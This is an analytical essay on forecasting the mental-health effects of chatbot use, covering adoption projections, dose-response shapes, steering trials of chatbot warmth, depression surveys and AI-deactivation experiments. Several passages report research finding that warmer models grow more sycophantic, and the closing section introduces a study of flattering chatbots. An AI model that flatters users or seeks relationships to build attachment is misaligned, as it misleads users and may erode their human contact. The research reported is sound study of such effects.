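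The British sample matched the census on demographics, but its members had signed up for a study that involved talking to an AI, and people who dislike the idea may have stayed away. Hadar Shoval's sample excludes people who don't use AI at all, so its 29.3% would be lower as a share of all Israeli adults. Among the respondents in severe distress, 47% had turned to AI for support. If that pattern holds elsewhere, the exposed group has a higher base rate of illness than the population, regardless of how chatbots affect them.

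RAND's November survey is the most useful of these for a forecast of young Americans because it also measured how often people asked for advice. An estimated 8.2 million had done so at least once. Of those, 42.8%, or about 3.5 million, did so at least monthly. About 1.4 million did so at least weekly, and just under half a million, or 1.1% of the age group, did so daily or almost daily. A forecaster with an effect size from a trial of daily use should multiply it by the half million daily users, not the 8.2 million.

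### Projecting the RAND figures to late 2027

A forecast for 2027 or later also needs a guess about growth. RAND's two surveys could inform that guess, since the same team asked similar questions and the share rose from 13.1% to 19.2%. RAND's press release describes the surveys as a year apart. If that is right, the trend can be extended two more years, to November 2027, in three simple ways.

The first projection assumes that the share keeps growing by the same factor each year. That factor was 19.2/13.1, or 1.47, so after two more years the share would be 19.2% × 1.47², or about 41%.

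A logistic curve rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off at a ceiling as fewer people remain who haven't started. It assumes that the share who have started, divided by the share who still could, grows by the same factor each year. If everyone might eventually ask a chatbot for advice, the ceiling is 100%. With that ceiling, the ratio was 13.1/86.9, or 0.151, in the early survey and 19.2/80.8, or 0.238, in the later one, which is growth by a factor of 1.58. Two more years at that rate would bring the ratio to 0.59, which corresponds to a share of 37%.

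If instead only 40% of young people would ever do this, the ratios are 13.1/26.9 and 19.2/20.8. The ratio then grows by a factor of 1.90 a year, and the projected share in late 2027 is 31%.

But the surveys were about eight and a half months apart, not a year. McBain and colleagues' November paper dates the earlier survey to 2024, but the earlier paper itself gives February and March 2025, and Okechukwu and colleagues cite the same months. The same rise in less time means faster growth, and November 2027 is 2.8 intervals away instead of two.

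| Growth model | Share in November 2027 if the surveys were 12 months apart | Share if they were 8.5 months apart |
|---|---|---|
| Constant growth rate | 41% | 57% |
| Logistic, 100% ceiling | 37% | 46% |
| Logistic, 40% ceiling | 31% | 34% |

Correcting the date moves the constant-growth projection by 16 percentage points, more than the whole spread between the three models in the uncorrected column.

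### Why two points cannot choose the curve

Once the forecaster has picked a ceiling, each of these models has two numbers left to adjust, a starting level and a growth rate. That is enough for all three curves to pass exactly through the two data points, so their fit to the data gives no reason to prefer one.

A third survey would be of limited help in choosing between the growth models. With the corrected dates, constant growth predicts 33% for November 2026, a logistic curve with a 100% ceiling predicts 31%, and one with a 40% ceiling predicts 28%. A survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, so it couldn't distinguish the first two and would have trouble ruling out the third. A later survey could separate the models more easily, but by then the forecast would be nearly due.

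The two data points are also uncertain. Even if both surveys were simple random samples, sampling error alone would give the constant-growth projection a 95% range from about 29% to more than 100%. Part of the rise may also come from changes in method. In November, RAND added "stressed" to the list of feelings, and many teenagers who wouldn't call themselves sad, angry or nervous would say they were stressed. RAND also named more chatbots as examples, including Character.AI, and drew on one survey panel instead of two.

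Other evidence can narrow the choice a little. Constant growth can't last, because it would take the share past 100% around the end of 2028. Bodner and colleagues estimate that perhaps 40% of people are open to using AI for mental health, which gives the lower ceiling some support, though willingness could rise as chatbots become more familiar. Kirk and colleagues found that newer models tend to be warmer, which might also attract more people. Allem and colleagues' 34% already equals the lowest corrected projection for 2027, although it comes from an older group and a different survey.

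### Growth in trying and growth in regular use

The RAND surveys give better evidence about growth than any of the curves. Among young people who had ever asked AI for advice, the share who did so at least monthly fell from 65.5% in early 2025 to 42.8% in November. As a share of all young people, these monthly users barely changed, going from 8.6% to 8.2%, while the share who had ever asked rose by nearly half. The samples are small enough that monthly use could really have risen or fallen by about two percentage points, but there is no sign that it grew as fast as the share who had ever asked.

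Nearly all of the growth also came from younger teenagers. Among those aged 18 to 21, the share who had ever asked rose from 22.2% to 24.1%, and the earlier figure comes from only 147 people. To produce the overall rise, the share among 12- to 17-year-olds must have doubled, from about 8% to about 16%. This looks more like younger teenagers trying something older ones had already tried than a whole generation coming to depend on it.

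The share of people who have ever asked a chatbot for this kind of advice is an awkward measure for projecting exposure. Someone who asked ChatGPT about exam nerves once in 2025 will still count in 2027, so the share can keep rising even if nobody's habits change. A forecaster should project trying and regular use separately. For November 2027, a reasonable central guess is that around 35% of young Americans will have asked a chatbot for such advice, with a range of perhaps 25% to 50%. That is near the bottom of the corrected projections because use has barely grown among the oldest group and the new wording probably exaggerated the rise. For monthly use, there is little reason in the surveys to move the central guess far from 8%, but a range of 6% to 15% would allow for some new users forming a habit. These ranges are judgements, and a single good survey in 2027 should override them.

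### What experts expect

Forecasts of daily use are more relevant to dose. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collected predictions from 339 experts in industry, academia and policy. The median expert predicted that 15% of adults would use AI for companionship daily by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, defines this group as adults who say they use AI at least once a day for companionship, emotional support, social interaction or simulated relationships. It put the share at 6% in 2025, and the median expert expected 30% by 2040.

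Going from 6% to 15% in five years requires growth of about 20% a year, and doubling again by 2040 requires about 7% a year. The RAND figures for having ever asked grew about 70% a year. The experts therefore expected daily use to spread far more slowly than RAND's growth rate would suggest, which fits the flat figures for monthly use. In the United States, 15% of adults would be about 40 million people.

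It is already hard to tell whether that forecast is on course. According to Shimabukuro, 36% of the companion users in the Elon poll talk to a bot daily. Since companion users were 27% of American adults, that makes about 10% of adults in May 2026, nearly half of the forecast rise from 6% to 15% in the first year. But Elon's definition counts using a bot for amusement, and a companion user's daily conversations may be mostly about work. Kirk and colleagues, whose wording is much closer to the panel's, put daily use in Britain at 4%. If whoever resolves the forecast uses a survey like Elon's, daily use could reach 15% by 2028, but on a survey like the British one, it would have to nearly quadruple by 2030.

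## Estimating how effects change with dose

To estimate the effect on both daily and occasional users, a forecaster has to know how the effect changes with dose. Dose can mean minutes of use per day, months of use, how much of the conversation is about emotional or personal matters, or how strongly the chatbot behaves as if it wants a relationship.

Chatbot dose can mean minutes per day, months of use, emotional content or warmth, and an effect measured for one kind of dose doesn't carry over to another. A programmer who spends six hours a day with a curt coding assistant gets very little emotional content or warmth, while a widower who has talked to a Replika partner for ten minutes every night for two years gets a lot of both, over many months but in few minutes a day. The evidence is also weaker for minutes and months, because most of it comes from observing what people chose to do, whereas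 researchers have randomly assigned emotional content and warmth in large trials.

### A trial that varied the chatbot's warmth

Kirk and colleagues controlled the dose most precisely, by altering the chatbot itself. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, and shifting those numbers in a particular direction can change how it replies. The team found a direction that made the model seek a relationship, with more humour, simulated emotion, personal disclosures and claims of lived experience. They then shifted Llama 3.1 70B, a model that anyone can download and modify, by different amounts along that direction. A setting of +1 gave the warmest chatbot, −1 gave the coldest, and 0 left the model unchanged. In a preliminary study of 297 people, ratings of warmth rose almost linearly with the setting, while the replies stayed about equally coherent.

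Users can talk a chatbot out of written instructions to be friendly, although such instructions would have been simpler to use. When the team simulated users who asked the chatbot to change its manner halfway through a conversation, the warmth of models with written instructions changed by about four points on a ten-point scale. The warmth of strongly steered models changed by less than a quarter of a point, so a participant who asked a cold chatbot to be a friend would still have received close to the assigned dose.

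In the main trial, the team randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to five settings from −1 to +1. Half talked about emotional and personal matters and the other half debated government policy. Within each group, half had a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. Participants talked for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, a total of 100 to 200 minutes, and about 90% reached the end. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

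People became more attached to the warm chatbots than to the cold ones. On 0–100 scales, they felt about 10 points more understood and were 6 points sadder when the week's conversations ended. Attachment was highest at the +0.5 setting and lower at +1, where the chatbot seemed to put people off. Since the team tested only five settings, the true peak could be some distance above or below +0.5.

Enjoyment and attachment also diverged over the month. In the first conversation, people rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth. Sadness at the end of the week increased, especially with warm chatbots. At the end of the study, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and their odds of doing so were twice those of people who had talked to it in just one session.

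None of this produced a detectable change in mental health. The team combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social connection into two scores, one for emotional health and one for social health. The difference between warm and cold chatbots was 0.00 SD for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 SD for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). Chatbot memory had no detectable effect on either score. The intervals are narrow for a psychology trial, so a large effect of warmth over four weeks is very unlikely. But they still include a shift of 0.05 SD, which is enough to matter across a whole population.

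The conversation topic did make a difference. People who talked about emotional matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 SD worse than people who debated policy, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.11. This gap may have arisen because debating policy helped people, rather than because confiding in a chatbot harmed them. Compared with the single-session group, the policy debaters ended up 0.09 SD better, while the people who talked about emotional matters ended up almost level (0.01 SD better, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.07).

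That comparison is weaker than the rest of the trial, because the team did not randomly assign people to one session or a month of them. The paper also gives the interval for the policy debaters as 0.08 to 0.25, which is not centred near the reported figure of 0.09, so at least one of these numbers is probably a misprint. Still, few people who confide in ChatGPT would otherwise have spent the time arguing with it about government policy. A forecast usually compares chatbot use with little or no use, and the trial's best estimate for that comparison is close to zero.

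### What the "dependency" profile measures

In the trial, for every 23 people who used a warm chatbot rather than a cold one, one more developed what Kirk and colleagues call a dependency profile. This figure, the number needed to harm, was also 23 for emotional conversations compared with political ones. It was 11 for emotional conversations with a warm chatbot compared with political conversations with a cold one.

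The team defined the profile using a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting it. They measured liking after every conversation by asking how likeable and engaging the chatbot was, and wanting once a week by asking how far participants agreed that "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". They then estimated each participant's trend in both measures. Participants fitted the dependency profile if their liking fell while their wanting rose, and 23.0% did. In the largest group, 45.2% of participants, both rose.

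The profile depends only on the direction of the two trends, so it is not a diagnosis. A person whose enjoyment fell by one point and whose sadness rose by one point would count just as much as someone who was distraught. People can fit the profile without losing control of their use, neglecting their friends or coming to any harm. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so the profile may include some people who were only sorry that the study was ending.

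The statistical evidence is also stronger for the 11 than for either 23. The team used one-sided tests, which look only for an increase. The result for warmth had a p-value of 0.025, which would be about 0.05, the usual cut-off, in a two-sided test. The combined result had a p-value of 0.002.

Suppose 10 million people have emotional conversations with warm chatbots every day. Dividing by the number needed to harm, 11, gives about 900,000 more people with the profile than if all 10 million had debated policy with a cold chatbot instead. Compared with a world without chatbots, the increase would be about 2.7 million, because people who have never used a chatbot can't miss one, and the odds ratio and number needed to harm together imply that roughly 27% of the trial's warm, emotional group fitted the profile. Both figures are far too high as estimates of how many people became ill, because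 the same trial found no effect of warmth on emotional or social health. The profile is a reason to follow such users for longer than a month, but forecasters shouldn't count it as an illness in a burden calculation.

### Released models have been getting warmer

Kirk and colleagues also gave 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and had another model score the replies from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking. Scores rose by an average of 0.95 points a year. The median 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as their own chatbot at a setting of +0.28, which is more than halfway from neutral to the setting where attachment peaked.

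In a separate check, one full unit of steering corresponded to about 2.4 points on a similar scale, so moving from +0.28 to +0.5 would be an increase of roughly half a point. At the earlier rate, that would take about half a year. If the trend continued, the typical model released in 2026 would be near the setting at which people became most attached.

Extending the trend much further would be a mistake, because developers train models partly on which replies users prefer, and users in the trial preferred moderate warmth to extreme warmth. Companies that follow those preferences would have a reason to stop near the level users like most. In the team's tests, making the steered model warmer also raised its sycophancy score, from 37% at a setting of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of a chatbot being friendlier from the effect of it being more inclined to agree.

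### Why heavy users' worse outcomes are not a dose-response

Everyone in the steering trial talked for about the same amount of time. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports another month-long trial, in which 981 people had to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day but could continue for as long as they liked. The trial randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, practical topics or no set topic.

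The assigned conditions had no significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. This fits with the steering trial's results on health, but it is weaker evidence because this trial, with about 327 people in each of the text and voice groups, would probably have missed any difference smaller than about 0.2 SD.

Participants who chose to use ChatGPT more did worse on all four outcomes. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, the companion paper by OpenAI and MIT researchers (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), divided the same participants into tenths by total time spent. The heaviest users socialised significantly less by the end of the month than at the start, and their dependence and problematic use had increased.

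The researchers assigned the type of chatbot and the topic, but the participants chose the dose. A graph of these results therefore may not show the effect of dose, even though it looks like a dose-response curve. In a hypothetical trial of 1,000 people, the chatbot has no effect on loneliness. During the month, 100 of them have a breakup or lose a job, and their loneliness rises by 4 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 10. Half of these 100 people respond by using the chatbot so often that they are among the 100 heaviest users. The heaviest users' loneliness then rises by an average of 2 points, compared with 0.2 points for everyone else. The chatbot caused none of this difference, yet at 0.18 SD it is larger than any effect on health in the steering trial. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start would not remove this difference, because the breakups and job losses came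 later.

Adjusting for time spent can introduce a similar error into a randomised comparison. In an earlier analysis of the trial, which Phang and colleagues summarise, people who used a voice chatbot were less lonely than people who used a text one for the same length of time. But the type of chatbot may have affected how long people used it. Among the heaviest tenth of users, the most common condition was the engaging voice with no set topic. Someone who types to a chatbot for an hour a day may be lonelier than someone who spends that hour with an engaging voice, so holding time constant can mean comparing different sorts of people. Fang and colleagues report no significant effect of any condition in their revised abstract.

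The trial has two other limitations for forecasting. On average, participants were slightly less lonely and socialised less after four weeks, but everyone had a chatbot, so we don't know whether the same would have happened without one. Also, only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the study, and the results could be misleading if people who felt worse dropped out at a different rate from the others.

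A randomised dose-response trial would assign people to, say, 5, 20 or 60 minutes of chatbot use a day. Researchers would compare the groups as assigned, so people in the 60-minute group who stopped after 10 minutes would still count as part of that group. Until someone runs such a trial, heavy users' results are better evidence about who uses chatbots heavily than about how heavy use affects them.

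Time spent with a chatbot is also a poor measure of emotional content. Phang and colleagues ran automatic classifiers on over 3 million ChatGPT conversations, looking for signs such as loneliness, affection or a request for support. Even among about 6,000 people who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice mode on at least one day, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. The signs appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations.

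The researchers also followed heavy users for up to three months. For most of them, emotional signs stayed level or became less frequent, but for a small minority they became more frequent. This is some evidence that heavy users don't generally drift towards emotional dependence, but it isn't evidence about people who had already been using ChatGPT heavily for a year when the study began.

### Depression, loneliness and reverse causation

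News reports that daily AI users had 30% higher odds of depression were based on a survey of 20,847 American adults in spring 2025. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) compared respondents' PHQ-9 scores after adjusting for age, income, education and other characteristics. People who used AI once a day scored 1.08 points higher (about 0.16 SD), and people who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher, than people who never used it.

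People who used AI several times a day did not have the highest scores, as they should have if each extra use did a little more harm. However, the two estimates are uncertain enough that scores could rise or fall modestly with more frequent use. Personal use was significantly associated with depression, but use for work or school was not. The association was largest among people aged 45 to 64 and was not significant among those under 25, although the paper's abstract singles out younger users.

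Adjusting for social media use made little difference. The team could not adjust for psychiatric diagnoses from before the survey, and they write that the results fit depression leading to AI use just as well as AI use leading to depression. Either direction would also explain why only personal use was linked to depression, since a depressed person has more reason to talk to a chatbot about their life but no more reason to use it for a spreadsheet.

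*Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (2026), by the same researchers, examined whether AI use or depression came first. It analysed repeated surveys from June 2024 to January 2025 as though they had been a trial, comparing people who used AI at least several times a week with people who used it less. It weighted the groups to be alike on the characteristics measured. If frequent use caused depression, the frequent users should have had higher depression scores than the others at the later survey. Their scores were 0.18 points lower, with a 95% interval from 0.94 lower to 0.59 higher.

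This is the best evidence so far that much of the earlier association was not an effect of AI. The interval excludes a difference of 0.86 or 1.08 points. But this comparison used a lower threshold for frequent use, at least several times a week, and only 54% of the people who met it in the spring 2025 survey used AI daily. If daily use raised scores by one point and less frequent use had no effect, the average across the whole group would be 0.54 points, just inside the interval. Many of the frequent users had presumably also started before the first survey, so their starting scores would already include any harm done by then. Only 3,109 of the 19,099 people in the first survey returned for the follow-up.

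In their abstract, Perlis and colleagues conclude that AI use is unlikely to increase depressive symptoms in most American adults. The interval better supports their statement, which appears in HMP Global Learning Network's *US study finds no link between AI use and depression*, that effects across the population "are likely to be modest on average". The interval includes a shift of 0.05 SD, about a third of a point on the PHQ-9, in either direction.

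There is evidence that using chatbots socially affects loneliness and that loneliness affects social use. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. In each survey, between 26% and 30% of respondents said they had used a chatbot socially in the past four months, which included asking it for advice on life decisions.

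Folk and Dunn's results depended on how they measured loneliness. When they asked a single question about feeling emotionally isolated, lonelier people went on to use chatbots more, and people who used chatbots more went on to feel lonelier. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to increase their chatbot use, but increased use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

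The disagreement has at least two possible explanations. Chatbots might affect a feeling of isolation that changes from month to month, but not the number or closeness of a person's relationships, which change slowly. Or the result from the single question might be a fluke, which is a real risk when researchers explore several measures. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory. On both measures, loneliness came before more chatbot use, so reverse causation is the more secure finding. Forecasters should therefore expect any simple comparison of users with non-users to make chatbots look worse than they are.

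Knowing the order of events doesn't fully solve the problem either. Someone who is slowly falling out with their family might start talking to a chatbot in March and feel isolated by July, and the chatbot use would seem to have come first even though the falling-out had already begun. Folk and Dunn asked about major life events to address this. According to Hedrih, a breakup tended to precede a fall in social connection but not a rise in chatbot use, which makes breakups an unlikely explanation. However, a yes-or-no question about events would miss a gradual falling-out.

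Other surveys suggest that who uses AI and why matter more than how much they use it. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness, but neuroticism, social network size and problematic use were relevant. *Beyond Frequency*, a 2026 study of Chinese university students, found no relationship between how often they used AI and their depressive symptoms. Using it for companionship was associated with slightly more symptoms, and using it to look up information was associated with fewer.

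Those associations may not reflect effects of chatbot use. In the Chinese study, using AI for writing and programming also went with more symptoms, and these associations were slightly larger than the one for companionship. It seems likelier that students with too much work use AI to get through it than that such help worsens their symptoms. The same caution applies to a Stanford study of companion users, in which people who disclosed more about themselves to a chatbot had worse wellbeing. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* notes that disclosure between people usually has the opposite effect. The difference might be due to the chatbots, or people in trouble might have had more to disclose. The steering trial avoided this problem by assigning topics at random, and people assigned emotional conversations did no worse than those who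 had a single session.

### Three shapes for the curve

Even with a perfect estimate of the effect at one dose, a forecaster would have to guess the effect at every other dose. If the dose-response curve is *linear*, each additional minute of use has the same effect. If it is a *threshold* curve, there is no effect until the dose reaches a certain level. If it is *peaked*, the effect grows up to some dose and then shrinks.

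Imagine a million users, of whom 900,000 talk to a chatbot for 10 minutes a day and 100,000 talk for an hour. A trial has shown that an hour a day worsens depression scores by 0.06 SD. At least three curves fit that result:

- **Linear:** each daily minute adds 0.001 SD of harm.
- **Threshold:** anyone who talks for half an hour or more has 0.06 SD of harm, and everyone else has none.
- **Peaked:** harm grows by 0.001 SD per minute up to one hour, then shrinks at the same rate and disappears at two hours.

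The table shows the average harm across all million users now and what it would be if everyone talked for two or three times as long.

| Daily use | Linear | Threshold | Peaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 0.015 SD | 0.006 SD | 0.015 SD |
| Doubled | 0.030 SD | 0.006 SD | 0.018 SD |
| Tripled | 0.045 SD | 0.060 SD | 0.027 SD |

With the threshold curve, doubling everyone's use doesn't change the average harm, because the light users stay below the half-hour threshold. Tripling use pushes 900,000 people over it and multiplies the average harm by ten. A forecaster who had seen use double with no increase in harm would have no warning of this.

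The table also shows why average use is a bad input. The average user in this example talks for 15 minutes a day. Under the linear curve, the harm at 15 minutes equals the average harm, 0.015 SD. Under the threshold curve, 15 minutes causes no harm, so a forecaster who used the average would miss all 100,000 people affected. Forecasters need the number of people at each dose, as in the RAND survey's split into daily, weekly and monthly users.

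For warmth, a peaked curve has the best support because Kirk and colleagues assigned warmth at random, but the outcomes that peaked were attachment and enjoyment. The trial gives no curve for mental health because warmth had no measurable effect on it. For minutes of use, the heaviest users' results in the ChatGPT trial look a little like a threshold, and the slightly lower depression scores of people who used AI several times a day would fit a peak, but self-selection could produce either pattern. Because there is no randomised evidence on minutes, it makes sense to calculate the total under all three curves and report how much the totals differ.

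All three curves can also describe a benefit, with the signs reversed. A few minutes with a chatbot might help a lonely person, while a third hour adds nothing. Use could also be beneficial at low doses and harmful at high ones, so the total effect on a population could shift from benefit to harm as use grew.

### From four weeks to several years

The two large trials lasted about a month, but people may use chatbots for decades. Suppose the 0.06 SD difference between emotional and political conversations was harm from emotional conversations, and 10% of users had probable depression at the start. If the harm appeared within four weeks and then stayed at 0.06 SD, about 11.1% would have probable depression a year later. If another 0.06 SD accumulated every four weeks, the total after a year would be 0.78 SD, and about 31% would have probable depression. If people adapted and the harm faded,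 the figure would return to 10%. The trial's data are consistent with all three scenarios.

Some trends from the trial can't continue for long. Sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose by about 2 points a week on a scale from 0 to 100. It started near the middle, so at that rate the average participant would reach the maximum in about seven months. The extra appeal of warm chatbots was shrinking fast enough to vanish after roughly two more weeks. If people had been free to stop using the warm chatbots, they might then have done so, which would have limited their dose. Or they might have carried on out of habit or attachment, as Kirk and colleagues worry. The trial can't show which would happen because it paid people to keep talking.

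The longer studies provide little evidence that effects build up steadily over time. In the emulated trial, the upper end of the interval corresponds to frequent users being about 0.09 SD more depressed after several months. Folk and Dunn followed people for a year and found, at most, that increased use predicted more loneliness on one of two measures. Neither study followed only people who confide in a chatbot every day, so both could have missed a build-up in that group.

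Extrapolating to several years also assumes that the dose stays the same, but the chatbots will change. A person who signed up in 2023 and kept the same habits would have been talking to a noticeably warmer model by 2025. People can also drift from practical to personal use. And those still using a chatbot after three years are a selected group, since people who disliked it or no longer needed it have left.

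For an average adult who regularly talks to an assistant about personal matters, a reasonable starting estimate is no effect on depressive symptoms after a year, plus or minus about 0.1 SD. That range would be too narrow for people who spend hours a day with a companion chatbot, because nobody has randomly assigned such a dose, or for under-18s, whom Kirk and colleagues did not recruit. A range twice as wide would be easier to defend for a five-year forecast, because no study has followed chatbot users for close to that long.

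## Estimating the loss of human contact

A chatbot could affect someone's mental health by changing how much contact they have with other people, even if the conversations with the chatbot had no direct effect. This could happen to people who never mention their feelings to a chatbot. For example, a woman who used to phone her father whenever the boiler broke, and now asks ChatGPT, has lost a call in which they probably talked about other things too. Most people use assistants for practical tasks, so a tiny effect of this kind could matter more to a population than a larger one limited to people who confide in chatbots.

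### How chatbots could change contact with people

Chatbots could reduce human contact by taking up time, though an hour with a chatbot may replace an hour of television rather than an hour with a friend. They could also remove reasons to ask people for help, for example with a boiler. The time spent with the chatbot would then matter little, because a two-minute answer can replace a half-hour call. Chatbots could also make other people seem less rewarding. A chatbot is available at 3 a.m. and rarely disagrees, so a friend who is tired, or who thinks you were wrong, may compare badly. Louis Fréget, who helped run a large French trial of personal conversations with AI, suggests that such conversations might also reinforce grievances or prolong brooding, so that a person feels less like going out or calling somebody (Osmonbekov 2026, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*).

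Chatbots could also increase human contact. Someone who finishes work an hour early with a chatbot's help can meet a friend, and someone who rehearses an apology with a chatbot may be more prepared to make it.

These explanations make different predictions. If chatbots reduce human contact mainly by taking up time, the heaviest users should gain the most contact when they stop. If chatbots also reduce contact because people ask them for help instead of asking each other, people who use them only for practical tasks should gain contact too when they stop. If chatbots mainly free up time, people who stop should work longer and socialise less. If chatbots make other people seem less rewarding, users' satisfaction with friends could fall before the time they spend with them does.

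### What happened when ChatGPT users stopped

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned 306 of them to avoid AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 to avoid them for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and detected any ChatGPT messages that participants sent, even from their phones. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the conversations the team collected.

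Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group (p = 0.028, implying a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.19 SD). In-person contact rose by 0.18 SD more, and participants' sense of having people to rely on rose by 0.10 SD more. Mood and general wellbeing did not change significantly.

Time spent working barely changed when people stopped using ChatGPT, which is evidence against the idea that it had been freeing up time for friends, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest effect. If the chatbot had mainly been taking up time, people who used AI for more minutes a day should have benefited more from stopping, but they did not. The gain in contact occurred among people who mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, as the help-seeking explanation predicts. When the team asked the 14-day group how their social lives had changed, 7.7% of the answers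 described asking people instead of an AI, such as asking relatives for recipes. Another 9.2% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions, and 42.3% reported little or no change.

People who had used ChatGPT for longer had a larger drop in loneliness when they stopped. If the coefficient refers to one standard deviation of account age, the drop was about 0.21 SD for people whose accounts were one standard deviation older than average and roughly zero for those whose accounts were one standard deviation newer. Perhaps long-term users gradually lose the habit of asking other people for help. But account age was not randomly assigned, and people who signed up early may differ from later users in other ways, such as working alone at a computer.

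### Reasons to discount the result

Participants knew which group they were in, so those who went two weeks without AI may have looked for signs that it did them good, and may have remembered more lunches with colleagues than they had. Having the comparison group stop for a day reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The trial found no clear improvement in mood, which is some evidence against this bias, because people who expect a break from AI to be good for them would presumably expect better moods as well as less loneliness.

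More people also dropped out of the one-day group. About 74% of them answered the final survey, compared with 86% of the 14-day group, perhaps because the 14-day group could earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group only $5.71. If the one-day group had kept as large a share of its people as the 14-day group, about 14% of those remaining would have been people who in fact left. For their absence to explain the whole 0.10 SD effect, their loneliness would need to have fallen by about 0.7 SD relative to that of the people who stayed. That is unlikely, but a relative fall of 0.2 SD would explain about a quarter of the effect. The missing people could equally have become lonelier, in which case the trial underestimated the effect.

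The team also chose its sample size to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, three times as large as the one it found. Estimates that only just reach statistical significance tend to be too large, because the study would probably have missed significance if chance had pushed the result the other way. Zhao and colleagues had planned to analyze only the first and last survey waves but used all of them. They report that an analysis closer to the plan gave an effect of similar size.

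The follow-up is harder to interpret. Two weeks after everyone could use AI again, the 14-day group was 0.16 SD less lonely than the one-day group. This is close enough to the earlier estimate that the gap may not have grown, but it evidently hadn't disappeared. The 14-day group reported using AI less than the others, but usage data from the 326 people who shared it showed no significant difference between the groups. The break might have restarted friendships that then continued without further effort. Or part of the original difference might have come from something other than access to AI, such as expectations or dropout, which would not go away when access returned.

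A forecast needs the effect of using chatbots, but the trial measured the effect of giving them up, and the two may not be equal and opposite. If friendships fade over years of not asking people for help, two weeks is too short to rebuild them, and the trial would understate the loss. It could also overstate the loss, because giving up AI for a study is unusual and gives participants something to talk about. A participant who asks a colleague for help with a spreadsheet and explains why may have a longer conversation than someone who had never used ChatGPT would. The trial also left out anyone who would not give up AI for $40 a week, and those people may be the ones whose social lives AI has changed most.

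### Daily personal conversations in France

The French trial tested the effect of starting personal conversations with AI, rather than stopping them. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked half of their adult participants to have at least one such conversation a day for 28 days, using an AI tool of their choice. The rest carried on as usual. According to Osmonbekov, the trial had 12,365 participants, about twenty times as many as the American experiment. Those asked to talk to AI became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives, reported more depressed feelings, and ate more dinners alone. They still tended to find the conversations pleasant, so users' enjoyment is a poor guide to whether a chatbot is making them less lonely.

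Counting the dinners people eat alone has an advantage over a loneliness questionnaire, because a person's mood can affect their answer to "How lonely do you feel?" more easily than their count of the dinners they ate alone last week. Using French surveys that began asking about shared meals in June 2025, Prati and Senik (2026) found in *Les malheurs du dîneur solitaire* that this count was strongly correlated with loneliness, depression and life satisfaction.

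The team's pre-analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), set out the outcomes before the trial and gave reasons to expect effects in either direction. Conversations with AI might help people reflect or make them brood, and might support their relationships or replace them. The results are more consistent with brooding and replacement.

The abstract gives the direction of the effects but not their size. The number of participants implies a rough minimum. The plan assumed that 8,000 people would finish, which would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.06 SD. With 12,365 people in two equal groups, a difference would usually have to be at least 0.035 SD to be statistically significant, or somewhat less after adjusting for people's earlier answers. The sample size doesn't imply a maximum, but a large effect would be surprising because a month of emotional conversations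 seemed to have little effect on emotional health in the British warmth trial.

Comparing the groups as assigned also estimates the effect of being *asked* to talk to AI. Some people in the AI group will have skipped days, and some in the other group will have had personal conversations with AI anyway. If the request raised the share of people having daily conversations by 50 percentage points and increased average loneliness by 0.05 SD, the effect on the people who changed their behaviour would be 0.10 SD.

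It is less clear that AI was the cause. The comparison group had no daily task, so the trial can't separate the effect of talking to AI from that of thinking about one's feelings and concerns every day. Writing about the same worries in a diary for 28 days might have made people brood just as much. The increase in dinners eaten alone is harder to explain this way, though people who are brooding may also turn down invitations. For a forecast, the distinction matters only if people would have brooded without a chatbot.

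### Whether other people come to seem less rewarding

Fréget's suggestion about grievances depends partly on chatbots agreeing with their users. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when people repeatedly take personal problems to a chatbot that agrees with them. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Over three weeks, participants had 12 conversations about matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

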